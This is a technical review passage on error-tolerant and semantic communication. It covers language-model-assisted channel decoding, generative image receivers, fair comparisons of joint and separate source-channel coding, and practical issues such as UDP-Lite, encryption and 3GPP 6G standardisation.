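*CL-SEC* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the channel decoder's bit probabilities rather than only its final text, and sends nothing back to the decoder. The sender removes spaces and punctuation and lists the length of each word in the header, which adds about 9% to the data. For a five-letter position, the receiver takes every five-letter word in its vocabulary and multiplies the probabilities of the bits that spell it. If no word is likely enough, the receiver blanks the position and uses a language model, mmBERT, to estimate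 how probable each candidate is in the sentence. It multiplies this probability by the one from the bits and picks the word with the highest result. A second language model restores the punctuation.

The tests used 150 articles and emails. With an LDPC code at 2 dB over a Gaussian channel, CL-SEC reduced the bit error rate (BER) after correction from 5.8 × 10^-3 to 4.2 × 10^-5. Much of this reduction came from the word list and the word lengths. At 1.5 dB, picking the most likely listed word without a language model cut the BER about elevenfold.

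In the test at 1 dB, letting the language model alone choose the uncertain words improved the BER by only about 1% over the word list, but combining its probabilities with the bit probabilities from the signal improved it by a factor of 5.5. Context usually leaves several reasonable choices for an uncertain word, and the signal is needed to choose among them.

A badly faded signal gives the receiver too little information to choose reliably between candidate words. Over a Rayleigh channel at 1 dB, where a fade lasted for the whole message, CL-SEC with a convolutional code reduced the share of wrong words only from 59% to 40%.

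### How large the gains are

The table compares each scheme with the same code decoded without a model, over a Gaussian channel. The papers define SNR differently, but this doesn't affect the gains in dB.

| Scheme | Data bits / transmitted bits | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sem-OSD | 64 / 127 | 0.9 to 1.5 dB |
| LLM-Viterbi | about 800 / 1,600 | about 1.5 dB |
| Hao and colleagues, repair only | eight blocks of 64 / 128 | 0.4 dB |
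| Hao and colleagues, repair checked against the signal | eight blocks of 64 / 128 | 0.8 dB |
| Yue and colleagues, repeated exchange | 1,040 / 1,248 | 3.4 dB |
| Park, Lyu and colleagues | 650 / 1,296 | 73% fewer wrong bits at 2 dB |
| CL-SEC, LDPC code | blocks of 362 / 720 | 139 times fewer wrong bits at 2 dB |

These comparisons mostly send uncompressed text, so part of the gain comes from redundancy that the sender could have removed. Yue and colleagues tested this for their largest gain, 3.4 dB. They compressed each 130-character message and used the saved bits for a stronger error-correcting code, which recovered 2.1 dB of the gain without any model at the receiver.

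A better compressor would probably close the rest of the gap between exact delivery and the repeated exchange. Yue and colleagues note that a language model can compress the same sentences to 4.8 bits per character, which would allow a code rate of one half instead of two-thirds. Based on the channel's capacity, the lower rate would gain about another 2 dB and put exact delivery nearly 1 dB ahead. However, the sender would have to run the language model, and one remaining bit error could ruin the whole sentence. Repair at the receiver therefore makes most sense when the sending device lacks the computing power to compress well.

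Delay also limits its use. At 2 dB, the repeated exchange took 59 milliseconds per sentence on a fast graphics card, compared with 9 for the ordinary decoder. A 5G retransmission takes only milliseconds and delivers the actual data. On a deep-space link, where a round trip takes minutes, repair is far faster than retransmission.

### Pictures from a generative model

InferCom, which Xu and colleagues compare with the 5G and DeepJSCC systems described earlier, does nearly all its computation on the server. The device replaces small areas of the picture with their average values and sends the bits over QPSK without an error-correcting code, using more power for the more important bits. This takes about 88,000 multiplications and 0.9 million additions, compared with 2.7 million and 7.1 million for JPEG. Because each average is independent of the others, a wrong bit damages only one small area.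 At the server, SUPIR, an image-restoration model with 3.2 billion parameters, generates a detailed picture from the coarse, speckled one.

Xu and colleagues score the result from 0 to 1 on its similarity to the original and on how good the picture looks. The pass mark is 0.9 for similarity, as mentioned earlier, and 0.8 for picture quality.

| Eb/N0 | Measure | DeepJSCC | InferCom |
|---|---|---|---|
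| 0 dB | Looks | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 0 dB | Similarity | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| −6 dB | Looks | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| −6 dB | Similarity | 0.65 | 0.88 |

Uncoded QPSK with equal power has a bit error rate of about 24% at −6 dB, so the generative model must be supplying much of what the viewer sees. InferCom's similarity of 0.88 is also just below its own pass mark.

The receiver requests another copy only if the picture fails these quality requirements, and it merges the copies by Chase combining. At −8 dB, this led to about 85% fewer retransmissions than in the 5G baseline and 75% fewer than with DeepJSCC. The 5G baseline needed frequent retransmissions because its fixed code can't work at that signal strength.

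The retransmission rule would also be hard to copy in practice because the receiver doesn't have the original picture and so can't calculate similarity to it. Xu and colleagues list a similarity measure that works without the original as an open problem. The receiver can rate how good the picture looks, but a convincing picture of the wrong object would pass. Xu and colleagues present both the similarity and quality scores as stand-ins for human viewing, not for other tasks. They didn't test whether a model gives the same answers about the generated pictures as about the originals.

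Other generative receivers do invent content. Diffusion models turn random noise into a picture, guided by the received data. In *Optimally Bridging Semantics and Data*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe how, when that data is noisy, these models add objects or details that never existed. Their method starts the generation from the received features instead of from random noise. In their simulations, this improved a score for structural similarity to the original by 49%, but a better average doesn't rule out an invented object in a particular picture.

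*Large Speech Model Enabled Semantic Communication* (Tian, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes a speech system that repairs missing data rather than wrong data, which suits ordinary networks that drop damaged packets. The system turns each 80 milliseconds of speech into eight tokens. The first carries most of the content, and the others carry finer sound detail. A speech model predicts lost tokens from the ones before them. The system needs only 0.55 to 2.06 kilobits per second and has a delay of about 460 milliseconds. A wrong guess about sound detail changes the voice slightly, but a wrong guess for the first token could change a word.

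### Plausible but false repairs

Multiplying the probabilities from the signal and the language model gives the fewest errors overall if the model's probabilities are accurate, but the remaining errors fall mainly on unusual messages. Suppose a sender writes "14 mg", which differs from "10 mg" in one bit. The signal favours "14" by 9 to 1, but the model gives "10" 50 times the probability of "14". The product favours "10" by more than 5 to 1, so the receiver outputs the wrong dose, even though an ordinary decoder would have got it right.

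A model that chooses words from context alone is more prone to error. In an example from Hao and colleagues, "A lady in a blue shirt" loses its first eight characters and the model restores it as "A girl in a blue shirt", with no sign of the error in the text. Wang, Du and colleagues show "corrupted" becoming "encrypted", which has the same number of letters and also fits the sentence.

A fixed vocabulary adds another risk. In CL-SEC, as Wang, Du and colleagues describe it, the receiver chooses only among listed words, so it would replace a rare name or an unlisted number with a listed word of the same length even if every bit arrived correctly. Removing punctuation can also change numbers. For example, "2.5 mg" is sent as "25 mg", and a language model has to infer whether the original had a decimal point.

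Three experiments give some idea of how often unchecked repairs go wrong:

- Hao and colleagues measured how often BART restored a single failed segment exactly, at an SNR of 1.5 dB. It succeeded 90% of the time for four characters, 64% for eight and 23% for sixteen. Some of the failures were harmless changes of wording.
- Li, Yue and colleagues gave the output of a standard decoder to a language model for correction, without any check. At 5 dB, the share of sentences with an error rose from 3% to 5%. The model must therefore have damaged at least one sentence in 50 that had arrived intact.
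- Park, Lyu and colleagues counted the bits that changed after the model's suggestions influenced them. Without the parity test at 1.0 dB, 39% of these changes turned a right bit into a wrong one. With the test, the figure was between 2% and 12% at all signal strengths.

These rates come from ordinary text. Hao and colleagues trained and tested on short sentences from the same collection, and BART without that training gave almost no gain. Repairs of medical records or part numbers could go wrong much more often. The studies count wrong bits, words and blocks or average the similarity of whole sentences, and do not report errors in numbers, names or negations separately. *Wireless Hallucination in Generative AI-enabled Communications* (2025) names the problem and also measures it by sentence similarity, which can miss a changed dose.

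The best check on a repair is the checksum that the sender attached to the original data, which a false repair almost always fails. Even if the receiver tries 1,000 repairs against a 24-bit checksum, the chance of accepting a false one is about 1 in 17,000. A repair that passes is almost certainly exact, so the model acts as a stronger decoder within a bit-exact system. In very short blocks, a checksum takes up too much space. With 16 data bits per block, even an 8-bit checksum would use half of them.

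Hao and colleagues check repairs against the received signal. A language model proposes 20 versions of the sentence, and the receiver encodes each version of the failed segment as the sender would. It then adds up the strength of the received symbols that disagree with each version and keeps the version with the lowest total. "A lady i" and "A girl i" differ in ten data bits, plus any parity bits that depend on them, so a usable signal can normally separate them. The check fails if the signal is too weak or the model never proposes the true text, which is most likely for a rare name. The receiver can then only notice that the best version fits poorly and ask for the segment again. Choosing the segments with the lowest confidence worked better than choosing at random among the suspect ones, by 0.2 to 1.1 dB depending on segment length.

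Yue and colleagues also propose testing whether the decoded text is plausible. This test catches garbled text, but it can't catch a false repair that the model chose because it was plausible, and it may reject a correct but unusual message.

Generated pictures are harder to check because InferCom sends no parity bits. A receiver could average the generated picture over the same areas as the device did and compare the result with the received values. If those values had little error, this would reveal a large invented object, but not a false detail smaller than the averaged areas, such as a digit on a distant sign.

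## Comparing error-tolerant and bit-exact systems fairly

A weak baseline can determine the result of a comparison in advance. InferCom's 5G baseline used a fixed code that could not work at the lowest SNRs tested, and SemanticNN beat raw images and features that had no error correction. Supporters of separate coding have also made choices that favor their approach, including in how they count energy.

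### A separate system that beat two joint ones

In *Separate Source Channel Coding Is Still What You Need*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) report that their separately coded text system beat two trained joint systems, DeepSC and UT, when all three used the same total energy. They tested the systems on text from European Parliament speeches.

The compressor uses GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million weights. GPT-2 predicts the probability of each possible next token, and arithmetic coding uses about log2(1/p) bits for a token with probability p. A token with probability one half takes one bit, and one with probability 1 in 1,000 takes about ten. An LDPC code then expands every 24 compressed bits to 49, which the sender transmits with BPSK. At the receiver, a small Transformer trained on this code estimates which bits the noise has flipped, and the same GPT-2 model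 is used to turn the corrected bits back into text.

The compressed text is fragile because GPT-2 predicts each token from the ones before it. One wrong bit can produce a wrong token, and every later prediction then builds on the wrong text. Ren and colleagues measured this with BLEU-4, which scores how many four-word sequences match the original, where 1 is perfect. At 0 dB, the score was 0.51 when they compressed 16 tokens at a time and 0.25 when they compressed 128. At 6 dB, the longer blocks scored slightly higher, at 0.9999 against 0.98.

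Over a Rayleigh fading channel, the system led on word-for-word accuracy, but at low SNR its output was less similar in meaning to the original than that of the joint systems. A joint decoder probably still produces a sentence on roughly the right subject when an arithmetic decoder has lost synchronization. Ren and colleagues also limit their conclusion to recovering text accurately, and accept that joint coding may have advantages when the receiver has to complete a task instead.

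The GPT-2 system needs about 960 billion operations, compared with 57 billion for DeepSC and 12 billion for UT. Replacing GPT-2 with a Transformer of 0.33 million weights, trained on the same speeches, cut this to under 5 billion with similar results. But the small model lacks GPT-2's ability to compress many kinds of text, a weakness it shares with DeepSC.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Source and Channel Coding*, tried to make the system less fragile. Their receiver flips the least reliable bits in several ways, decodes each version and picks one that is both plausible as text and consistent with the signal. At 0 dB this raised BLEU-4 from 0.46 to 0.77. But in that test the receiver already had about half of the text without errors, and a fair comparison would include the transmission resources used to deliver it.

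### Counting the energy of an analogue value

Systems that send different numbers of symbols need a common energy scale. Ren and colleagues start from the SNR per symbol of their own system, SNR_ref, and give every rival the same total energy:

SNR = SNR_ref + 10 log10(N_ref / N)

N_ref is the number of symbols the GPT-2 system sends, and N is the number the rival sends. The comparison is fair in giving a 3 dB higher SNR to a rival that sends half as many symbols, because that rival can put twice the energy into each one.

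DeepSC and UT produce 16-bit floating-point numbers, and Ren and colleagues argue that sending one takes far more energy than sending one bit. They therefore add 10 log10(16), or about 12 dB, to the formula for these systems. They describe this as a penalty, but adding 12 dB to a competing system's SNR gives it a stronger signal. The effect depends on what N counts.

Suppose GPT-2 compresses a 20-word sentence to 240 bits, which the LDPC code expands to 490 symbols. DeepSC would send the same sentence as 320 numbers, using the 16 numbers per word that Wang and colleagues list for it. The table shows the SNR that DeepSC would get under four ways of counting.

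| How the count treats each number | N | DeepSC's SNR relative to SNR_ref |
|---|---|---|
| One amplitude | 320 | 1.9 dB higher |
| 16 separate bits | 5,120 | 10.2 dB lower |
| 16 separate bits, with 12 dB added | 5,120 | 1.9 dB higher |
| One amplitude, with 12 dB added | 320 | 13.9 dB higher |

Ren and colleagues define N as the number of floats. Taken literally, this gives the last row, where DeepSC has a large advantage, but the resource use their text describes corresponds to the second row. The joint systems did better on the usual scale of SNR per transmitted value, and in this example counting amplitudes favours DeepSC slightly more than that scale does. The reversal in the published ranking therefore probably comes from the resource use attributed to floats.

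Calculating transmission energy from the number of stored bits doesn't suit an analogue system. The radio sends each number as one amplitude, and the energy depends on the size of that amplitude, however many bits the computer used to store it. At an SNR of 10 dB, one amplitude can carry at most ½ log2(11), or 1.7 bits, and carrying all 16 stored bits would take about 96 dB. The calculation would be right for a system that sent the stored bits one by one, but a designer who sends bits would first round each number to a few levels, as SemanticNN does with three bits.

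Analogue values are hard to send with existing digital radios, but that is a reason to build and test digital versions. Ren and colleagues included a version of UT that sends 30 bits, and their system's lead over it doesn't depend on the 12 dB. They note that they didn't test newer digital joint systems, which may do better.

### Separate coding trained for a task

A system with separate source and channel coding can also be trained for a particular task. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Task and Data Oriented Semantic Communications*, trained an image compressor to jointly minimize the number of bits, the error in the picture and the error of a classifier applied to the received picture. An arithmetic coder turns the compressed features into bits, and an ordinary channel code protects them.

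On CIFAR-10 at an SNR of 10 dB, with about 154 symbols per image, classification accuracy was 17.5% higher than with DeepJSCC. At −5 dB, with about 1,100 symbols per image, it was 25% higher than with a DeepJSCC system trained at 3 dB. Both results assume an ideal channel code that operates at capacity.

The lead over DeepJSCC was smaller when Huang and colleagues used a real code instead of an ideal one. Their LDPC code, with a rate of 2/3 and 16QAM, carries 2.67 data bits per symbol, whereas the ideal code carries 3.46 at 10 dB. On ImageNet pictures with 0.3 symbols per pixel value, the lead in picture quality fell from 3.7 dB to 1.2 dB. At 0.02 symbols per value, or about 3,000 per picture, the classifier's top-five accuracy was 1.8% higher than with DeepJSCC. Because the real code had a fixed rate, the system's performance also dropped sharply at low SNR. At medium bandwidths, BPG, a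 standard image format that isn't trained for the task, gave better classification than the tuned compressor.

The accuracy results show that a bit-exact link can benefit from compression tuned to a task. They don't show that separate coding beats joint coding, because the DeepJSCC system used for comparison was trained only to reconstruct images. Huang and colleagues also trained the classifier on the output of their own compressor. A fair comparison would train both systems for classification.

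### Recent results for images

*DiT-JSCC* (2026) reports one of the strongest recent results for joint coding. Its sender extracts a picture's content with DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, and its fine detail with a second network, then sends both as analogue symbols. The receiver generates a picture by running a diffusion model for 50 steps, guided by the noisy symbols. The tests used 100 ImageNet pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, each sent as 4,096 symbols.

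The conventional baseline compresses single images with VTM, the reference software for the recent video standard VVC, and protects the output with a 5G LDPC code. SwinJSCC is an earlier joint system without a generative decoder. The scores measure how closely the received picture matches the original in the representations of two vision models, with 1 being a perfect match.

| System | DINOv2 score at 0 dB | CLIP score at 0 dB | DINOv2 score at 5 dB |
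|---|---|---|---|
| VTM with LDPC | 0.720 | 0.844 | 0.797 |
| SwinJSCC | 0.878 | 0.915 | 0.937 |
| DiT-JSCC | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.969 |

In another test, the language model GPT-5.5 described the original and received pictures. The BLEU-4 score between the two sets of descriptions was 96% for DiT-JSCC and 47% for VTM.

Other recent comparisons favour separate or standard components. *Spatial Token Interleaving and Two-Pass BP Decoding for Semantic Image Transmission* (2026) turns images into tokens and sends them in ordinary 5G LDPC blocks. At medium to high SNR, this method beat two joint systems by at least 1.2 dB in PSNR. In *Feature Importance-Aware Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2025), a very large joint network only matched modern codecs on PSNR at 10 dB, though it was faster.

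These results are compatible because DiT-JSCC was tested with very few symbols, a weak signal and scores that reward recognisable content, whereas the other two tests used better channels and measured pixel error. The DiT-JSCC paper predicts that competing pixel-based methods will recover more detail as bandwidth grows.

### A checklist for reading a comparison

The following eight checks cover the choices that most often change the outcome.

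1. **Equal energy, bandwidth and delay.** Matching energy alone isn't enough. If the total energy is 1,000 times the noise power per symbol, spreading it over 100 symbols gives an SNR of 10 dB and a capacity of 346 bits. Spreading it over 1,000 symbols gives 0 dB and 1,000 bits. The system with ten times the bandwidth can send nearly three times as much data with the same energy. Maric adds that both systems should have the same side information, such as a shared model or text that has already arrived.

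2. **A current codec.** A win over JPEG says little about a win over VTM. Some studies have no separate system at all. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Source-Channel Coding for Semantic Communication*, argue that the best semantic communication requires joint coding because it accepts distortion. The separation theorem already covers distortion, and their experiments compare their system only with other trained joint ones.

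3. **Compression tuned to the task on both sides.** *Task-Oriented Visual Feature Compression via Residual Vector Quantization for Device-Edge Multimodal Inference* (2026) notes that discarding data irrelevant to the task can shrink a message more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. A bit-exact link can make that saving too. The model at the receiver also needs equal training, which the comparison by Xiao and colleagues lacked. They report a lead over every benchmark. If that includes the one that received all the visual tokens without channel errors, the link can't explain the lead.

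4. **A code rate that adapts to the channel.** *Closing the Semantic-Edge Gap* (2026), a survey, cites a BLEU score above 0.7 for DeepSC at −5 dB, compared with under 0.3 for Huffman coding with 64QAM. But 64QAM puts six bits in each symbol, about 15 times what that channel can carry. *Effective Depth in Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) is a better model, because it tries every combination of modulation and code rate at each SNR within the same number of symbols. Its slowest setting still carries half a bit per symbol, which can't work below about −3.8 dB. The slowest 5G setting could in theory work down to about −9.5 dB.

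5. **Retransmission where the deadline allows it.** A test that counts an image as lost after one failed block describes a link with no time for a second attempt. Elsewhere, the comparison should count the average number of symbols, including repeats, needed to deliver the image.

6. **Computing cost.** Codecs differ widely. In *OSD-JSCC* (2026), coding and decoding a test picture took 8.15 seconds with VTM and an LDPC code, and 0.075 seconds with BPG and the same type of code. A joint encoder can be light or heavy as well. The survey cites a language model that took 3.85 seconds to encode a message through a remote service, compared with 3.13 milliseconds for a small joint encoder on the device. Timings also need care. Wang and colleagues list 45 seconds for both the GPT-2 system and a version with Huffman coding, although GPT-2 takes about 270 times as many operations. A part that both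 versions share, perhaps the channel decoder, must account for most of that time.

7. **Channels and tasks outside the training.** Huang and colleagues tested a DeepJSCC system trained at 3 dB on a 12 dB channel, where its pictures were 4.3 dB worse than those of their separate system with a real LDPC code. An ordinary channel code needs no training for a new subject or a new task, so a test that matches the training conditions hides one of its main advantages.

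8. **Worst cases as well as averages.** Since a high similarity score can hide a changed number or negation, a study should report how often the model's answer changed and how much the results varied between runs. Readers should also check that a curve shows measurements. Maric's own curves, in which conventional transmission collapses near 3.5 dB while joint coding keeps working at −6 dB, are simulations drawn to illustrate trends in the literature.

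### The checklist applied to DiT-JSCC

DiT-JSCC is a useful test of the checklist because its baselines are much stronger than most. The table applies it to DiT-JSCC's main comparison, which is against VTM and an LDPC code at 0 dB.

| Check | What the study did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, bandwidth and delay | Same SNR and 4,096 symbols for both systems, but decoding with DiT-JSCC took 5.3 seconds | Equal energy and bandwidth, unequal delay |
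| Current codec | VTM, plus the generative codecs PerCo and DiffEIC on larger pictures | Passes |
| Tuned compression | VTM minimises pixel error, while the scores reward content. DiT-JSCC uses DINOv2 both in its encoder and as a score | Favours DiT-JSCC |
| Adaptive code rate | The team searched for the best LDPC setting and used a rate of 1/3 with four-symbol modulation at 0 dB | Mostly passes |
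| Retransmission | None | Matters little on a steady channel, but could matter under fading |
| Computing cost | Reported for the generative systems. The sender also runs DINOv2 and an image-captioning model | Partly passes |
| Untrained conditions | A separate model for each SNR, with training and test pictures both from ImageNet | Fails |
| Worst cases | Averages over 100 pictures, with no accuracy on a task | Fails |

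The best-supported result is that DiT-JSCC delivers more recognisable pictures than VTM when the link carries very little data. At a rate of 1/3, the 4,096 symbols carry about 2,700 bits, so VTM must compress a whole picture into roughly 340 bytes. An ideal code would allow about 4,100 bits, which would narrow the gap but probably not close it. DiT-JSCC also leads on the CLIP score and on measures of texture, so its use of DINOv2 doesn't explain the whole lead.

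The claim that joint coding caused the improvement is weaker. VTM lacks a generative decoder, and the DiT-JSCC team found that their system's generative decoder was an important source of the gain. DiT-JSCC also scored better than PerCo and DiffEIC, which is more informative because both pair a generative decoder with a conventional LDPC code. The three systems still differ in their networks and training. To isolate the effect of joint coding, the team could round DiT-JSCC's features to bits, protect them with an LDPC code and retrain the same decoder.

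The fading results need checking before anyone relies on them. At 5 dB, BPG and VTM each have the same scores on the Rayleigh channel as on the steady channel, across all six measures. Fading should normally make a conventional system worse, so one set of numbers may be a copy of the other.

Decoding delay limits where DiT-JSCC's advantage applies. A link that sends a million symbols per second delivers its message in about 4 milliseconds, but the receiver then takes 5.3 seconds to decode it. In those 5.3 seconds, the same link could deliver an exact copy of the 100 KB photograph from the first section, even at the slowest 5G setting. Sending the exact copy would use about 1,300 times the transmit energy, so DiT-JSCC still suits a sender with little power and a receiver that can wait.

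It is not yet known whether a model would answer questions about these pictures correctly. The closest evidence is the test with GPT-5.5, in which DiT-JSCC did much better than VTM. But a short description of a street can be the same for the original and the received picture even if the diffusion model has changed the number on a bus.

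## Using error-tolerant transmission in a real network

In most experiments so far, one team controlled the sender, the simulated channel and the receiver. In a commercial network, different companies make the application, the phone's radio, the base station and the server, and standard interfaces connect them. An error-tolerant design has to fit those interfaces or require changes to them.

### What the application and the radio each know

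An application that sends features to a server can determine which ones matter to the task, but it has no information about how noisy the link is. The radio measures the link constantly, but it receives only a string of bits from the application. Separate coding works well with this division because the radio can adapt its channel code without information about what the bits mean. A joint code needs information about both the features and the link in one place.

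*Rateless Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Khosravirad, 2025) explains why the application and the network cannot simply share what they know. If the application gave the network its uncompressed data, the application would lose its privacy and the interface would become complex. Channel measurements sent to the application would often be out of date on arrival. Many connections also cross several links, such as a radio hop, a satellite and a fibre cable, and other users' traffic changes how much each link can carry.

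### A code that the network can shorten

Khosravirad's solution keeps the joint code in the application, and the network chooses how much of it to send. A trained encoder turns a picture into a fixed number of bits, with the most important first. The network picks the fastest modulation that should keep the bit error rate (BER) at or below a target of 5%, works out how many bits fit, and cuts the rest off the end. It also sends the receiver the number of bits dropped, so that the receiver can use a decoder trained for that length.

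The code is "rateless" because the encoder doesn't need to know the final length. Training builds the code in steps. The first encoder produces 128 bits, and its decoder learns to restore the picture from those bits when 5% of them are wrong. Training then freezes this encoder and decoder and adds a second encoder, which produces another 128 bits, and a second decoder, which uses all 256. After ten steps the code has 1,280 bits, with a decoder for every length at which the network might cut it.

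The tests used 128 symbols to send each 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 picture. On the best channels, 1024QAM carries ten bits per symbol, so all 1,280 bits fit, but only the first 128 fit on the worst channels. At low SNR, the ten-step code produced pictures with more than 5 dB better quality than a code trained only at full length, while the two were nearly equal at high SNR.

The code did less well than DeepJSCC. Khosravirad attributes this to passing bits between the application and the network instead of analogue values. Bit errors also keep the link below the channel's capacity. At an SNR of about 14 dB, the link carried five bits per symbol. If 5% of those bits are wrong, they convey at most 3.6 bits of information, while the channel's capacity is 4.7. Khosravirad suggests adding a conventional code, such as LDPC, to lower the BER and keep it steady without removing every error. The study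 measured picture quality rather than task accuracy and compared the code only with other joint codes, so it doesn't show an advantage over exact delivery.

The network can't hold the BER steady if its channel estimate is wrong. Khosravirad therefore sets a limit, ε, on the probability that the BER exceeds its target. With ε at 1%, the network chose slower modulation than it usually needed, and the average BER fell to almost a tenth of the target. With ε at 5%, the link carried more bits, and picture quality was within a fraction of a decibel of what it was with perfect channel knowledge.

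An operator offering this service would have to make new guarantees about the BER limit, how often the link may exceed it, and how many bits the network may drop. Every link on the path would also have to forward damaged data. Khosravirad suggests using checksums to estimate how many bits are wrong instead of to reject the block. A smaller change would let an application mark parts of one packet for different levels of protection, which would support the unequal protection described earlier.

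### UDP-Lite

UDP-Lite, a variant of the internet protocol UDP that dates from the late 1990s, already lets damaged data reach the application. The sender chooses how many bytes the checksum covers, with a minimum of the 8-byte header. This number takes the place of UDP's length field, which isn't needed because the receiver can work out the length from the size of the packet. The receiver discards a packet if there is an error in the covered part, but passes errors in the rest of the packet on to the application.

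Suppose the first 40 bytes of a 1,000-byte payload hold the most important features, and the BER after correction is 10^-4 with independent errors. Ordinary UDP accepts the packet only if all 8,064 bits of header and payload are correct, which happens 45% of the time. If the UDP-Lite checksum covers only the header and the first 40 bytes, the packet is accepted 96% of the time. The transport protocol that Wang and colleagues proposed, described in the first section, has no checksum over the payload, so it can't guarantee that the most important features arrive without errors.

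UDP-Lite is only a partial remedy because ordinary 5G and Wi-Fi radios use their own checksums to find and discard damaged blocks before UDP-Lite can deliver them. Some firewalls and home routers may also block UDP-Lite because its protocol number differs from UDP's.

### Encryption

Whether encrypted data can tolerate bit errors depends on the type of encryption. A stream cipher uses a secret key to generate a string of random-looking bits, then flips each message bit where the string has a 1. The receiver uses the same string to flip those bits back. The table shows what happens when the character "5" is sent over a link that gets one bit wrong.

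| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| The character "5" | 0110101 |
| Key bits | 1100110 |
| Encrypted, as sent | 1010011 |
| As received, with the fifth bit wrong | 1010111 |
| Decrypted | 0110001, the character "1" |

A stream cipher preserves error tolerance because one wrong bit on the link becomes one wrong bit in the decrypted message. But the packet's counter must arrive intact because the receiver uses it to generate the key bits. With the wrong counter, about half of the decrypted bits would be wrong.

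This property is also a security weakness. An attacker who knows where the digit is can change "5" to "1" by flipping the same bit, without knowing the key. Authenticated encryption prevents this by adding a tag, typically 128 bits long, that the sender computes from the message and the key. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the whole message if the two tags differ. This check can't distinguish tampering from noise, so the receiver also rejects the message if a single bit error remains after error correction.

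5G encrypts data on the radio link like a stream cipher, and operators can choose whether to authenticate user data as well. Many applications add their own encryption, and the current version of TLS, which protects web traffic, always authenticates. In May 2026, a 3GPP group agreed on inputs for the authenticated encryption expected in 6G, according to Ofinno's report on that month's standards meetings, *6G's Foundations Take Shape in Dalian* (2026). If 6G applies this encryption to all user data, error-tolerant applications will need an exemption.

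Leaving features unencrypted would avoid the problem but expose private data. An eavesdropper can run the device's encoder on any number of pictures and train a network to turn the resulting features back into pictures. Systems like DeepJSCC make this easier, because every legitimate receiver already has a decoder that produces the picture.

There are several ways to combine error tolerance with some security:

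- **Leave out the tag.** SRTP, the standard protocol for encrypting internet calls, allows this. The content stays secret, but an attacker can alter it unnoticed.
- **Authenticate only the important part.** Like UDP-Lite's partial checksum, this protects the header and the most important features. An attacker can still change the rest, possibly by enough to change the model's answer.
- **Split the message into pieces with a tag each.** At a BER of 10^-4, a 1,000-byte message with a 16-byte tag arrives intact 44% of the time. Each of ten 100-byte pieces with its own tag arrives intact 91% of the time, and the ten tags add 160 bytes, or 16% of the message. The receiver gets gaps instead of wrong values.
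- **Correct the errors before decrypting.** If errors are independent, adding about 84 bits to the 1,000-byte message lets the receiver correct up to six errors, and more than six occur only about once in 40,000 messages. The overhead is 1%.

The last option delivers exact bits, and at this BER it keeps full authentication with the least overhead. At the 5% BER in Khosravirad's design, even an ideal code would need 40% more bits, so the case for tolerating errors is stronger there. Analogue systems also can't use a normal cipher, because they don't send bits. Researchers have trained such systems to resist eavesdroppers, but a system trained against one set of eavesdroppers may not resist a better one.

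### Keeping both ends matched

A trained encoder and decoder share a private format that changes with every retraining, whereas a ten-year-old JPEG file still opens because its format hasn't changed. As with DeepSC, the sender and receiver must switch versions together, and a design without checksums gives no warning of a mismatch. The sender therefore needs to include a version number, which must arrive without errors.

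Updates also take up bandwidth. Khosravirad estimates that a network with 10 million weights takes about 38 MB, nearly as much data as 400 photographs of 100 KB each. Such an update saves bandwidth overall only if the device sends hundreds of images before the next one. The weights on SemanticNN's device side take less than 100 KB, about one photograph, so updating them uses far less bandwidth. Khosravirad describes a choice between a large network that handles many kinds of data and small ones tailored to each. Small networks save storage on a device with one job, but a new job requires another download.

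A company that runs both the app and the server can update them together, or keep old decoders on the server until every phone has the new encoder. It can also retrain only the decoder for a new task, although the decoder can't recover details that the old encoder discards. Keeping the encoder and decoder matched is much harder when the joint code is part of the radio, because the phone and the base station usually come from different manufacturers. Five phone makers and four base station makers would need 20 encoder-decoder pairs if they trained one for each combination of manufacturers.

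3GPP calls an AI model split between the phone and the base station a "two-sided model". In 3GPP's *Moderator summary on AI/ML for 6GR* (2025), the moderator proposed that companies consider the burden of collaboration between manufacturers when they assess such models. China Mobile noted that a phone's model may change as the phone moves between areas. CATT, a Chinese equipment maker, wanted AI features to keep working when a phone passes from one cell to the next, and LG Electronics proposed a fallback to methods without AI. These were suggestions for further study, not agreements. Ofinno reports a firmer decision from May 2026 that operators should be able to tell when a model is being sent over the network, so that they can manage congestion, without being able to inspect the model.

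### What 3GPP has agreed

Neither of two recent accounts establishes that semantic communication is already part of 6G. *6G AI/ML for Physical-layer*, by Jiang, Yu and colleagues, describes a prototype speech system from Samsung Research, not a standard. The system uses joint source-channel coding and modulation (JSCM), in which a trained network turns sound directly into radio symbols. In a July 2026 article, *张平院士：6G构筑未来世界的神经网络* ("Academician Zhang Ping: 6G builds the neural network of the future world"), Zhang Ping, a professor at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, writes that 3GPP has adopted semantic communication results from Zhang's team, but names no specification.

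3GPP's own documents support a much weaker claim. Its *Draft reply LS on 6GR system parameter evaluations* (2025), a letter between working groups, lists the 6G agreements that RAN1, the physical-layer group, had reached by November 2025, including the decision to use LDPC codes for data. RCR Wireless (2026) describes the general principle as keeping proven 5G technologies.

According to the same letter, ten contributors had submitted early simulations of joint source-channel coding (JSCC), and eleven had submitted early simulations of JSCM. Zhang's university was in both groups. All of the simulations concerned channel reports, which a phone sends to describe radio conditions to the base station, and none covered users' images, speech or features. Whether to include these findings in the study's final report is a separate question, according to the letter. This may be what Zhang means by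 "adopted", but it is only a topic under study.

| Technique | Status in 3GPP |
|---|---|
| LDPC codes for data in 6G | Agreed in the 6G study |
| Trained compression of channel reports, for 5G | In the specification-writing stage in February 2026 |
| JSCC and JSCM for channel reports, for 6G | Under study, with companies still discussing how to evaluate JSCM in May 2026 |
| Scheduling and retransmission suited to AI tokens | Early simulations from two companies in 2025 |
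| JSCC for users' images, speech or features | Absent from RAN1's list of AI uses for 6G in November 2025 |

The 5G entry, from 3GPP's *FL summary 1 on CSI compression via two-sided model* (2026), is the closest of these techniques to a finished standard, and it keeps compression separate from channel coding. The agenda item "joint channel coding and modulation" in 3GPP's *Session Notes of AI 10.3.2* (2026) has a misleading name, because it covers the choice of symbols and code rates but not source coding.

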